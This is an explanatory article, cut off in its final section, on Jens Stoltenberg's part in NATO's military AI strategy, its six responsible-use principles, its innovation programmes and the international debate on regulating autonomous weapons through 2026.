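# Jens Stoltenberg on NATO's AI strategy, military AI and arms control

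## Stoltenberg's office and his 2019 call for norms on new weapons

Jens Stoltenberg (born 1959) is a Norwegian economist and Labour Party politician who was Secretary General of NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, from October 2014 to October 2024. During his tenure, NATO wrote its first policies on military artificial intelligence (AI), and Stoltenberg argued that new weapons technologies, including AI, needed international rules. He argued this in Brussels in October 2019 and returned to the subject in speeches in September 2021 and April 2023.

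Stoltenberg came to NATO after more than twenty years in Norwegian politics. He started in 1990 as a state secretary (a junior minister) for the environment, then ran the ministry of industry and energy and later the finance ministry. He was prime minister from March 2000 to October 2001 and from October 2005 to October 2013. These dates come from the Norwegian government's *Jens Stoltenberg*. NATO's members appoint a Secretary General for an initial four-year term. They extended Stoltenberg's term four times, as NATO noted when he left.

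Stoltenberg became Norway's finance minister on 4 February 2025, according to the Norwegian government's *Minister of Finance Jens Stoltenberg*. He had already agreed to lead the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of national leaders and defence experts, but in September 2026 he chose to stay in Oslo and serve only as co-chair, as Norway's News in English reported in *Stoltenberg will be sticking around* (2026). He was still finance minister in mid-November 2026, when Fossen's *Stoltenberg slår tilbake mot milliardærene* (2026) reported his case against large tax cuts.

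### What the office allows

The Secretary General is NATO's chief civilian official, and most of the job is getting governments to agree. By NATO's description, he chairs the North Atlantic Council (the alliance's main decision-making body) and other senior committees, proposes items for discussion, mediates disputes between members, speaks publicly for the alliance and heads its international staff. Only the member governments, which NATO calls the Allies, can make decisions. The Council decides by "unanimity and common accord", according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, so one government can block a proposal.

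A Secretary General therefore cannot pass rules that bind the Allies. He cannot sign an arms control treaty for them either, because states sign those themselves. He also does not command their forces. The Supreme Allied Commander, NATO's top general, holds a separate post, according to GZERO Media's *Who is incoming NATO chief Mark Rutte*.

When Stoltenberg called for norms on AI, he was raising the subject for discussion. A Secretary General is supposed to voice the members' common positions, but his 2019 wording on new technologies, "we need to consider", committed no government to anything. Texts that all the Allies adopt carry more weight. Speeches by his deputy, Mircea Geoană, are separate from Stoltenberg's, though readers easily confuse the two.

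### The INF Treaty and New START

Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons, usually with some way to check that the parties keep them (verification). Stoltenberg's case rested mostly on two agreements between Washington and Moscow.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of the Soviet Union's deployment of SS-20 missiles in the 1970s. NATO responded in 1979 with what it called a dual-track decision to station new American missiles in Europe while offering negotiations. The 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, according to Forces News' *NATO Chief*, and by Stoltenberg's count it led to the destruction of almost 3,000 of them. The United States and other Allies, some citing their own intelligence, later concluded that Russia was deploying a missile the treaty forbade. Both parties withdrew, and the treaty collapsed in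 August 2019.

The INF Treaty banned all the missiles it covered, so a single one was enough to show a violation. New START, in force from February 2011, set ceilings instead, which meant that weapons had to be counted. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in all. The two governments checked each other through on-site inspections, data exchanges, notifications, telemetry (the signals a missile sends during a test flight), and satellites and other intelligence tools.

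New START inspections halted in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as The Washington Times (2026) recounted. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and both sides then withheld their data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian strategic arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to respect its central limits for one more year, but Washington never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

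Negotiations on a successor had still not begun by December 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three powers, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) did report Trump saying that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were a good thing. A day later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect formal two-way or three-way nuclear talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

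### The speech of 23 October 2019

Stoltenberg spoke at a NATO conference on arms control and disarmament in Brussels, less than three months after the INF Treaty ended. According to NATO's transcript, he began with his military service in Norway in 1979. When the nuclear alarm sounded, conscripts put on a jacket, hood and gloves to cover their skin, and they had a brush to remove radioactive dust from their clothes. After the INF Treaty eight years later, he said, "we all felt safer. And we were safer."

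He then named three sources of stress on arms control. The first was Russia, which he said had broken the INF Treaty, had suspended its part in a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and had never opened an exercise to mandatory observation under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on inspecting military activities. The second was new players. North Korea and Iran were spreading missile technology, and China had hundreds of missiles of the kind the INF Treaty prohibited, though it had never been a party to the treaty. The third was new technology. Arms control had traditionally been about "counting warheads, controlling numbers and distances", he said, but now there were cyber weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles, drones, autonomous weapons, AI and biotech. International rules generally did not constrain their military use.

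That last claim was too broad. The laws of armed conflict apply to any weapon a soldier uses, and the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. AI and autonomous weapons did lack rules written specifically for them.

Stoltenberg made four proposals:

- preserve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons
- adapt nuclear arms control to new realities, which included bringing in China
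- modernise the Vienna Document, with snap inspections of snap exercises
- consider new rules and standards for emerging technologies, "including advanced missile technology"

Under the fourth, he made the remark most relevant to AI: "Of course, we cannot count algorithms as we do warheads." He said transparency and predictability were still needed, for example through norms on the military use of "certain new technologies". A norm is a shared expectation about conduct and need not be legally binding. He did not say which technologies he meant or what a norm might require.

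Probably very little work had gone into the idea by 2019. Stoltenberg said that NATO was preparing two concrete sets of proposals, one on how Allies could contribute to disarmament verification and one on the spread of missiles, including hypersonic ones. Neither was about norms for AI. NATO's (2019) summary of the speech repeated the four proposals but left out his mention of algorithms.

### Why inspectors can count warheads and not algorithms

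Stoltenberg gave no reasons for the remark, but they can be inferred. A nuclear arsenal consists of large objects in known places and changes slowly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that reloading 50 empty American missile silos would take several years. Putting more warheads on submarines would take many months, because each boat has to return to port. A government cheating on New START would have had to do so slowly, at sites the other side was watching.

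Software has none of these properties. A targeting program that runs on one drone can be copied to ten thousand at almost no cost, so an inspector learns very little by counting copies. It fits on a drive that anyone can hide. An update after the inspector leaves may let a drone that needed human approval for each shot pick its own targets. Much of the same code also has civilian uses. A traffic department can use a program that recognises vehicles, so finding it on a computer does not prove a military purpose, and few governments would accept a ban on it.

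Secrecy is a further difficulty. Reading the code of a targeting system may show the other side how to fool it, whereas counting the warheads on a missile reveals only their number. A state therefore has good reason to refuse a code inspection even if it is keeping its word.

Warheads can be hard to count too. They sit out of sight on top of their missiles, and after inspections stopped, the State Department could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number in 2024. Some of what AI depends on can also be counted: drones, launchers, and the data centres where developers train large models. A treaty could cap any of these, but a cap on drones would not show which of them can select and attack a target without further human action, which is what makes a weapon autonomous.

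So Stoltenberg fell back on transparency and norms. The closest existing model is probably the Vienna Document from his list, under which states let one another observe their military exercises. For AI, governments could publish their rules on who must approve an attack, or give notice of certain tests. The weakness of this model is that states can get around it. In the same speech, Stoltenberg complained that Russia had done so for years.

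Stoltenberg held nuclear proposals to a stricter standard. He rejected the treaty banning nuclear weapons partly because it had "no mechanism for verification", and he dismissed a Russian offer to freeze missile deployments unless Russia first "verifiably destroys" its new system. Norms on algorithms would fail both tests. The looser standard for them is defensible only while the norms require little, since an Ally that follows such a norm then gives up much less than one that scraps its missiles, and so loses less if a rival cheats.

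Stoltenberg also wanted to use new technology to make verification "more effective and less intrusive", and he cited the commercial satellite images that already tracked North Korean missile tests. His idea is still relevant. With inspectors shut out, the Federation of American Scientists now points to a scheme in which states would use remote sensing to count each other's missile launchers and track their bombers. In conference remarks published by NATO (2026), a speaker similarly argued that AI could help strengthen verification and compliance. These methods help with checking missiles but do little to help with checking software.

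### Questions from the floor

Rachel Rizzo of CNAS, an American think tank, interviewed Stoltenberg after the speech and asked whether China would accept that transparency was in its interest. "Today, China does not agree," he answered. An official from China's foreign ministry then confirmed this, saying that China had no interest in three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia at that point, though it did not want an arms race either. The official asked which other countries Stoltenberg hoped to include. Stoltenberg named none, but replied that China had the world's second largest defence budget, that "with major power comes major responsibilities", and that the American proposal for talks among the three countries was a good one. He did not expect NATO to be a formal part of the talks.

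A reporter from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle said the Soviet Union had signed the INF Treaty only because of pressure from American missiles in Europe. This may be the hardest objection to Stoltenberg's argument. He answered that New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still in place, but did not address the point about pressure.

The last questioner told Stoltenberg that NATO "is not a player in arms control" and asked for a timetable. Stoltenberg conceded that NATO was "not a signatory" to the agreements, but said it had coordinated the Allies' positions and sometimes hosted negotiations. Allies had helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty at NATO's old headquarters, and the United States had consulted them throughout the INF talks. He gave no timetable, but said that in 1986 he would have called a ban on all intermediate-range missiles "absolutely impossible", and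 that the ban was agreed in 1987.

### Does the Cold War precedent carry over?

When a Dutch commentator asked what Putin stood to gain from cooperating, Stoltenberg gave three reasons for his optimism. He said that arms races are dangerous and expensive for everyone, and that Moscow had made such agreements before, under Leonid Brezhnev. He also cited his own work with Soviet officials from 1990, on a joint environmental commission that dealt with nuclear waste from submarines, pollution and fish stocks.

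The risks Stoltenberg mentioned, accidents and miscalculation, are at least as easy to imagine with AI weapons that act faster than their operators can. His point about expense applies less well to AI. Each additional missile costs money, but software costs almost nothing to distribute once written, and companies pay for much of the underlying research for commercial reasons, so governments have less to save by agreeing to stop.

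The bargaining is also harder to reproduce. In 1987 each side gave up missiles in exchange for the other's, and each could check that the other had destroyed them. A government that promises to delete a program cannot show that it kept no copy. Stoltenberg told Rizzo that the agreements with the Soviet Union rested partly on trust "but also very much" on verification. His precedent is good evidence that hostile governments can reach agreements that experts have dismissed, but it offers almost no evidence about whether they could police an agreement on software.

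A state's commitments about its own conduct avoid part of this difficulty because they do not require foreign inspectors or China's signature. The six principles for AI in defence that the Allies adopted in 2021 were commitments of this kind.

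## The 2021 AI strategy and the competition with China and Russia

The six principles are part of an AI strategy that NATO's defence ministers agreed to on 21 October 2021. Most of the strategy is about getting AI into Allied forces quickly and protecting it from rivals. Stoltenberg had argued over the previous year that other powers were challenging NATO's technological lead.

### From a list of technologies to a strategy

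NATO's leaders were late to take up emerging technologies. The alliance's 2010 Strategic Concept, which set its overall aims, mentioned them only once, in passing, according to Herzog and Kunertova's *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024), which draws on interviews with senior officials in Brussels. In December 2019, six weeks after Stoltenberg's speech about warheads and algorithms, Allied leaders agreed on a roadmap for what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies. It covered seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. NATO's Science and Technology Organization did not help draft it, and Herzog and Kunertova point out that data, autonomy and space are not really technologies.

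The leaders also asked Stoltenberg to lead a review of the alliance's future, which became the NATO 2030 initiative. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, he set out his priorities, including innovation, in June 2020, and in July he appointed an advisory group of 12 outside experts from companies and universities. In March 2021 the group published four recommendations: teach NATO's staff more about technology, build a network of innovation centres, find new ways to finance companies, and form partnerships with industry and academia.

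Defence ministers had already endorsed an overall technology strategy, "Foster and Protect", in February 2021. It was meant to help Allies develop and adopt technologies with both civilian and military uses, and to keep rivals from exploiting or interfering with them. NATO had few specialists for this work. About a quarter of its personnel took part, many learning on the job, and Herzog and Kunertova found that other departments lost key experts to it. NATO planned a separate strategy for each technology, starting with AI.

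### The technological edge

In October 2020, Stoltenberg told GLOBSEC, a Slovak security conference, that technological dominance had always been key to NATO's success and that "those who do not share our values" were now challenging it. He listed China's heavy investments in missiles, nuclear weapons and AI but did not call it an enemy, according to NATO's transcript. His language had hardened by his press conference of 15 February 2021, when he placed China and Russia "at the forefront of an authoritarian pushback" against the international order. The day before ministers agreed the AI strategy, he spoke of "authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies" (quoted in Kaushik, 2021, *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

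The description fits China better than Russia. Herzog and Kunertova judge that Russia invests less in these technologies than China or the United States, though it wants to add AI to weapons it already has, especially drones. They also note that the United States spends several times as much on emerging technology each year as all of Europe, so there was also a large gap within the alliance. Defense News reported that Stoltenberg warned against a technological gap between Allies. At GLOBSEC he said that two ships whose radar and tracking systems cannot communicate "may as well be in different oceans".

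On 4 February 2021, Stoltenberg told a group of young advisers to NATO 2030 that people had not foreseen the brutality of the First World War because they had not thought through how the Industrial Revolution would change fighting. According to NATO's transcript, he feared the same mistake with AI, facial recognition, autonomous weapons and quantum computing. He concluded that NATO had to keep its edge and that arms control needed a way to deal with algorithms. The comparison is a better argument for arms control than for keeping an edge, because both sides had industrialised by 1914 and neither won quickly.

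It is also hard to pursue an edge and arms control together. On 6 September 2021, at NATO's annual arms control conference in Copenhagen, Belgium's ambassador to NATO asked how the alliance could reconcile arms control with deterrence. Stoltenberg replied that governments do not sign such agreements "to be kind or nice". He said balanced, verifiable agreements make the Allies safer and let them deter attack with fewer nuclear weapons. This works for warheads because both sides can stop at the same number, but only one side can have an edge. A government that is behind in AI will not want rules that keep it there, and one that is ahead has little reason to give up its lead.

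### Combined technologies and export controls

Stoltenberg was more specific in his Copenhagen speech than he had been in 2019. He named autonomous platforms and AI, said "they can all be weaponised", and called again for new rules and standards. According to NATO's record, he said in answer to a question that the consequences mattered most when AI, facial recognition and autonomous systems were "merged together in new weapon systems". For example, the autonomous flight used to deliver medicine and the facial recognition used to unlock phones could be combined in a weapon that hunts a particular person. Rules written for each technology separately might not cover such a weapon.

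The questioner had asked whether the West needed a new version of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. "I don't suggest that we should re-establish COCOM," Stoltenberg said. But he did not want Allies to invest heavily in advanced technologies and then make them easily available to countries that would use them to build weapons against NATO. He proposed using NATO to work out a common understanding of what to share. A year earlier, at GLOBSEC, he had wanted Allies to agree on common principles for exports.

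This position was cautious, probably because the Allies disagreed about China. France and Germany had deep economic ties with Beijing, as Herzog and Kunertova note, while most eastern European Allies shared the American and British view of China as a rival. The technology strategy of February 2021 had called for strong national export controls. These are weaker than a common list, because a buyer refused in one country can try another.

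### Why ethics came into it

On 4 February 2021, one of the young advisers proposed that NATO set ethical norms for new technologies. Stoltenberg agreed that NATO should set standards, though he called the subject "uncharted waters". On 15 February, he told reporters that he wanted NATO to be "the platform to address ethical aspects of these technologies", according to Defense News.

NATO also had a practical reason to publish ethical principles. Armies now get much of their new technology from private companies, and many civilian researchers think defence work is unethical. Herzog and Kunertova describe NATO's principles partly as a signal to such people that the alliance is trustworthy. David van Weel, then the NATO official in charge of emerging security challenges, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he often heard panellists say they did not trust military AI. "We are a trusted user,"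 he said. The principles were therefore also a way to keep the technological edge. This gave NATO a reason to publish principles that few people would object to, though it does not make them insincere.

### What the ministers agreed

NATO has published only a summary of the strategy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the full text contains stricter rules. The summary has four aims:

- lead by example in the responsible development and use of AI
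- speed up the adoption of AI and improve interoperability (the ability of different countries' forces to work together)
- protect Allied AI and the ability to innovate
- guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups

The strategy's summary does not name China or Russia, and it does not mention autonomous weapons, an omission that Kaushik criticised. It also proposes no rules for rivals, although Stoltenberg had called for new rules in Copenhagen six weeks earlier. At his press conference on 22 October 2021, Stoltenberg said the strategy would "set standards for responsible use". None of the nine reporters who questioned him asked about AI.

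Before NATO adopted the six principles, some Allied governments had already publicly committed to similar ones, as NATO (2020) noted. The closest model is probably the US Department of Defense's 2020 list, which requires AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's list has lawfulness as a separate principle and bias mitigation in place of "equitable". The Allies call their principles a baseline, apply them to all types of AI, and state that the principles do not replace existing obligations.

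### One system under the six principles

Suppose an Ally buys software that scans drone images and marks vehicles as possible targets. The software draws a box around a truck and shows a score, and an officer decides whether to attack.

Lawfulness means developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply. The law already requires the officer to attack only military targets, and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. It sets no maximum error rate for software, so two governments could accept the same rules and still disagree about whether this program is good enough to use.

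In the principle on responsibility and accountability, the Allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Someone must answer for each strike, most likely the officer who approves it. But if the software marks a new vehicle every 20 seconds, an officer who approves each one is formally responsible and may be checking almost nothing. The wording also does not require a person to approve every attack, so a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon could count as clearly responsible for whatever it hits hours later.

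Explainability and traceability require AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for reviewing it. The software would have to store the image, the score and the officer's clicks so that investigators could reconstruct a mistake. It should also show why it marked the truck. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), Anneken, Burkart and colleagues tried this with a photograph of a whaling ship. They work for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. Their program scored "training ship", which they treat as a mostly civilian class, at 28% and "patrol boat", a military one, at 20%. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected a score, showed that the harpoon had raised the military score. A person who saw this could work out that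 the ship was a whaler.

They chose that photograph to make the point, and their program's confidence score was visibly low. Software can also give a wrong answer a high score, which leaves an officer less reason to open the heatmap. How much explanation is "appropriate" remains open. Simona Soare, a senior lecturer at Lancaster University, told Defence and Security Systems International that there was "no formula" for putting this principle into practice.

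The reliability principle requires each system to have a well-defined use, and the Allies must test its safety, security and robustness within that use throughout its life. If the testers used summer images of open farmland, the army should not fly the drone over a snowy town without new tests. But the principle sets no minimum score, and high overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the drone photographs 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The software finds 95 of those 100 and wrongly marks 2% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 198, as military. It classifies almost 98% of all the vehicles correctly, but about two thirds of those it marks as military are civilian.

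Governability means that people must be able to detect unintended consequences and intervene, for example by switching the system off. The officer therefore needs the power to overrule the software and the power to stop it. Either power helps only if somebody notices the problem, and an officer who never learns which of the destroyed trucks were civilian will not notice it. The principle also does not specify what a more autonomous version should do when jamming cuts its link to the officer.

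The bias mitigation principle requires "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI and its data. The Allies explain this mainly in terms of personal traits such as gender and ethnicity, but software that identifies vehicles can be biased in a different way. A pickup truck with men in the back may carry fighters in one country and farm workers in another. If the developers trained the software only on images of fighters' trucks, it will probably mark the farm workers as well. Since the principle requires only steps, a government could take some, fail to remove the bias, and still comply.

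### Objections and NATO's reply

A month after the ministers' decision, Kaushik wrote that terms such as "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable" needed explanation. Kaushik also regarded Turkish drones in Libya as autonomous weapons, and asked whether an Ally that misused AI would itself count as a malicious state actor, a question to which the summary contains no answer.

Enforcement is the larger gap. Soare said that "these are voluntary principles" with no mechanism to enforce them. Herzog and Kunertova also count NATO's reliance on national authorities to monitor compliance among its difficulties. The summary allows testing and certification at NATO level, at national level, or both, so a government can examine its own targeting software under its own procedures. A year later, ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board to help Allies put the principles into practice.

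Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said in the same magazine article that agreeing on the principles had been a lengthy process. NATO had 30 members in 2021, some with their own AI principles and others with none, and any of them could have blocked a stricter text. Loutas expected continuing review among the Allies to close the gap between what the principles said and how they were used. He rejected the idea that principles deprived NATO of a military advantage, and said they were like "seatbelts not like brakes".

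NATO also argues that common principles help forces that fight together. If a Dutch drone marks a vehicle and sends its position to Polish gunners, the Polish commander has to decide whether to trust the mark. When both countries test software for defined uses and keep records, the commander at least knows what to ask for. But the commander would need a shared test standard to judge the answer, and the principles do not include one.

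The need for consensus explains the soft wording well, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out any duty to report, at least from the public summary. The Allies could have kept full control of their weapons and still agreed to tell one another, in confidence, how they test them. Soare thinks discipline will also come from soldiers refusing to use software they do not trust. That is plausible for software that misses tanks, but less reassuring for software that marks too many civilian cars as targets, because the people it endangers do not decide whether to use it.

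### DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund

Stoltenberg told his young advisers that governments had developed nuclear technology, the internet and GPS, but that much new technology now came from private companies. He wanted to know how a NATO technology body could work with start-ups. At a summit in Brussels in June 2021, Allied leaders approved two programmes for working with them.

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) runs competitions in which companies propose solutions to a defence or security problem it sets. The winners receive grants, advice on working with the military, and access to test centres and possible users. DIANA opened its first three competitions in June 2023 and chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants that November. In March 2024 it roughly doubled its network, to 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centres in 28 countries.

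Herzog and Kunertova call DIANA's financial incentive "almost symbolic". DIANA had a budget of 50 million euros, while DARPA, the American military research agency NATO officials compare it to, had more than 4 billion dollars a year. Herzog and Kunertova doubt that the grants can sustain a start-up with a single product, and warn that some of the technologies may never suit an army. DIANA has chosen more companies since 2023, but NATO's official timeline, updated in November 2026, gives figures only for the first group. The timeline does not mention any DIANA product that an Allied force has adopted.

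The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund that buys shares in young companies. The aim is for a few of them to grow enough to cover the losses on those that fail. Participating governments provide the money, and a professional team manages the investments. Seventeen Allies signed up in October 2021, and Sweden became the 24th in March 2024. The United States, Canada and France have not joined. The fund has 1 billion euros to last 15 years, an average of about 67 million a year.

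The fund announced its first direct investments in June 2024. Evertiq named four companies: ARX Robotics, which makes robots for defence and civilian use; Fractile, which develops technology for neural networks; iCOMAT, which makes light composite structures for aircraft and cars; and Space Forge, which supplies semiconductor materials. By June 2026 Tech.eu's *NATO Innovation Fund* counted 11 deals with 10 companies. Those funding rounds raised 258 million euros from all investors, including the fund.

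NATO Innovation Fund (2025) announced a new investment team and a sharper focus on urgent military needs. In June 2026 the fund hired a partner to invest through other funds in countries where start-ups struggle to find capital. Investing in ten companies in two years is not alarming for a fund with a 15-year life. Whether Allied forces end up using what these companies make is a better test than the number of deals.

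The NATO Innovation Fund has leverage that the AI strategy lacks, because it can refuse to invest. It applies binding exclusions and a "Responsible Use framework" to controversial weapons, according to its *NIF Principal Adverse Impacts Statement 2025* (2026). These rules apply only to companies that want its money, not to the software that Allied governments build themselves or buy elsewhere.

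## Autonomous weapons, Ukraine and the offer of rules to China, 2022–2023

On 13 October 2022, a year after the Allies adopted the six principles, their defence ministers moved to put them into practice by setting up the Data and AI Review Board and approving NATO's first plan for autonomous systems. In April 2023 Stoltenberg suggested that NATO might agree with China on rules for military AI.

### The Data and AI Review Board

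Each government nominates one member of the board, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO (2022) listed philosophy, law and computer science among the fields for nominees. The board first met on 7 February 2023, and its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and experts in ethics. Finland and Sweden took part as invitees because they had not yet joined the alliance.

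The board has most influence over the "NATO Enterprise", which means the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. Staff who run AI projects there must periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. In early 2023 NATO itself was trying out AI in cyber defence, climate change and image analysis. National governments can use the board's guidance or ignore it, and they own almost all of the alliance's weapons, so the board has least influence over them. The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

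Its first job was to write a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check new AI projects against the principles. NATO planned it as a process standard, which judges how a team builds and tests a system. For software that marks vehicles as targets, such a standard could require developers to record which images they tested it on and how an officer can switch it off. The standard might not settle whether wrongly marking 2% of civilian vehicles as targets is acceptable.

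The board began drafting the certification standard at its February meeting and was supposed to finish by the end of 2023. On 28 November, C4ISRNET reported that NATO's David van Weel still expected it to meet that deadline. The board probably missed it. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a NATO adviser's slides from May 2024, lists the creation of the board among the alliance's milestones but no certification standard. NATO's official timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have finished the standard and kept it internal, but that would be of little help to the companies it was meant for.

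The alliance does have a related tool. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, who ran the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, said that his team had worked with NATO to adapt the Pentagon's toolkit to NATO's six principles. The toolkit is an interactive checklist that takes project managers through the relevant laws, ethics and good practice. Johnson hoped that an Ally would eventually be able to accept another's certification without repeating the tests, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. NATO's version is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is.

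### The Autonomy Implementation Plan

Much of NATO's published summary of its plan for autonomous systems is about getting them into service. The Allies want to hold regular exercises with new equipment and to combine systems from several countries. They also want to reach "a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems", which suggests that they did not have one in 2022. Any rule on autonomous weapons has to start with that understanding, because the weapons differ widely. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles and a drone that spends hours hunting for vehicles can both attack without further human action, but few people are equally worried about both.

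The six principles apply to all autonomous systems that use AI. For lethal autonomous weapons, the Allies also promised to align with guiding principles that governments had endorsed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. According to NATO's summary, these principles affirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to every weapon, and that the CCW is an appropriate forum for dealing with autonomous ones. The summary does not call for a ban or state whether a person must approve an attack.

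Existing law covers these weapons, but a commander's judgement of the risk to civilians can be out of date by the time the weapon fires. For example, a commander might send a drone to search ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles over two hours. The law requires the commander to weigh the risk to civilians before launching it. If a line of refugees drives into the area on tractors an hour later and the drone attacks them, whether the commander broke the law depends largely on what he or she could have foreseen. A more specific rule could limit the area and duration of the search so that the commander's judgement would still be sound when the drone fired.

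The Allies also warn in the summary that rivals may use disinformation to make the public distrust military autonomy, and they promise to counter it. Foreign governments may well try this, but many people distrust autonomous weapons for their own reasons, and the summary offers no way to distinguish their distrust from the kind caused by disinformation.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

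Stoltenberg had listed autonomous weapons among the new dangers since 2019. In his April 2023 speech he said that AI and autonomous systems "come with great potential risks that need to be understood and managed", according to NATO's transcript. He did not say in that speech whether he wanted a ban or how much control a person should keep over an attack.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has been much more definite. Guterres (2025), in *Secretary-General's video message to the informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called machines that can kill without human control "morally repugnant" and said international law should ban them. He wanted a binding treaty by 2026. He and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed for one in 2023 and renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026.

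Guterres and Spoljaric argue, partly on moral grounds, that a machine should not choose which people to kill. They also warn that autonomy makes it harder to establish responsibility for mistakes, and that weapons that make war easier to wage will undermine peace efforts. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, objects that such weapons reduce people to data points. The appeal calls for less than a blanket ban, as Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) pointed out, and the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed that anyone had used such weapons in battle.

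In a September 2023 declaration quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, Caribbean governments outlined a possible treaty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, uncontrollable or designed to attack people, and regulate the rest. A ship's missile defences could probably remain legal under such a treaty. In 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, recommended banning any autonomous weapon that uses facial recognition. Stoltenberg had warned about that combination in Copenhagen in 2021, though he had asked for rules and standards in general terms.

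The main argument against a treaty is that existing law is enough if governments apply it. The United States largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, and Britain has also pointed to existing international law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. The practical advantages of this approach are that governments do not have to agree on a definition and an army can keep a useful weapon while it works to make it safer. But the approach leaves each government to decide whether its own controls are good enough.

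Verification is a harder problem for the treaty's supporters, because a software update can remove the need for a pilot's approval. The best reply is that much of the law of war already works without inspectors. Nobody can verify in advance that soldiers will not shoot prisoners, but investigators look at what happened afterwards and courts can punish those responsible. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work the same way if it required armies to record who approved each strike. Like the existing law, it would deter careful governments more than reckless ones.

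Most governments want to go further than NATO's plan. In November 2023 a UN General Assembly committee adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In 2025, 156 states supported a similar text. But voting for a resolution that expresses concern commits a government to very little, and the states that develop the most advanced weapons matter more to a treaty than their number suggests.

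### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating. NATO's members were divided. France, Germany and Italy had joined a group of 50 states, led by Ireland, that asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Belgium was one of seven countries that proposed launching negotiations. The United States opposed a timetable for a binding agreement, and Britain did not support the Irish statement. Since NATO acts by consensus, it could hardly have taken a position for or against a treaty.

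The conference ran past its deadline into Saturday 21 November. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, followed the wording through the last night. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning, the draft committed states only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

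Løvold supports a treaty, but the Associated Press described the result similarly. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty.

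Half empty seems closer, because any of the 128 parties can block the text in 2028, just as Russia did in 2026. Governments do now have a task and a date, and the wording doesn't rule out a treaty. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. They would probably get a stronger treaty that way, but one without Russia or the United States.

### Arms control during the war in Ukraine

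On 18 April 2023, almost fourteen months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Stoltenberg spoke to NATO's conference on arms control, which the US State Department was hosting in Washington. He took part by video link, according to The Japan Times. He accused Russia of choosing to dismantle arms control and of threatening to place tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus to deter the Allies from helping Ukraine.

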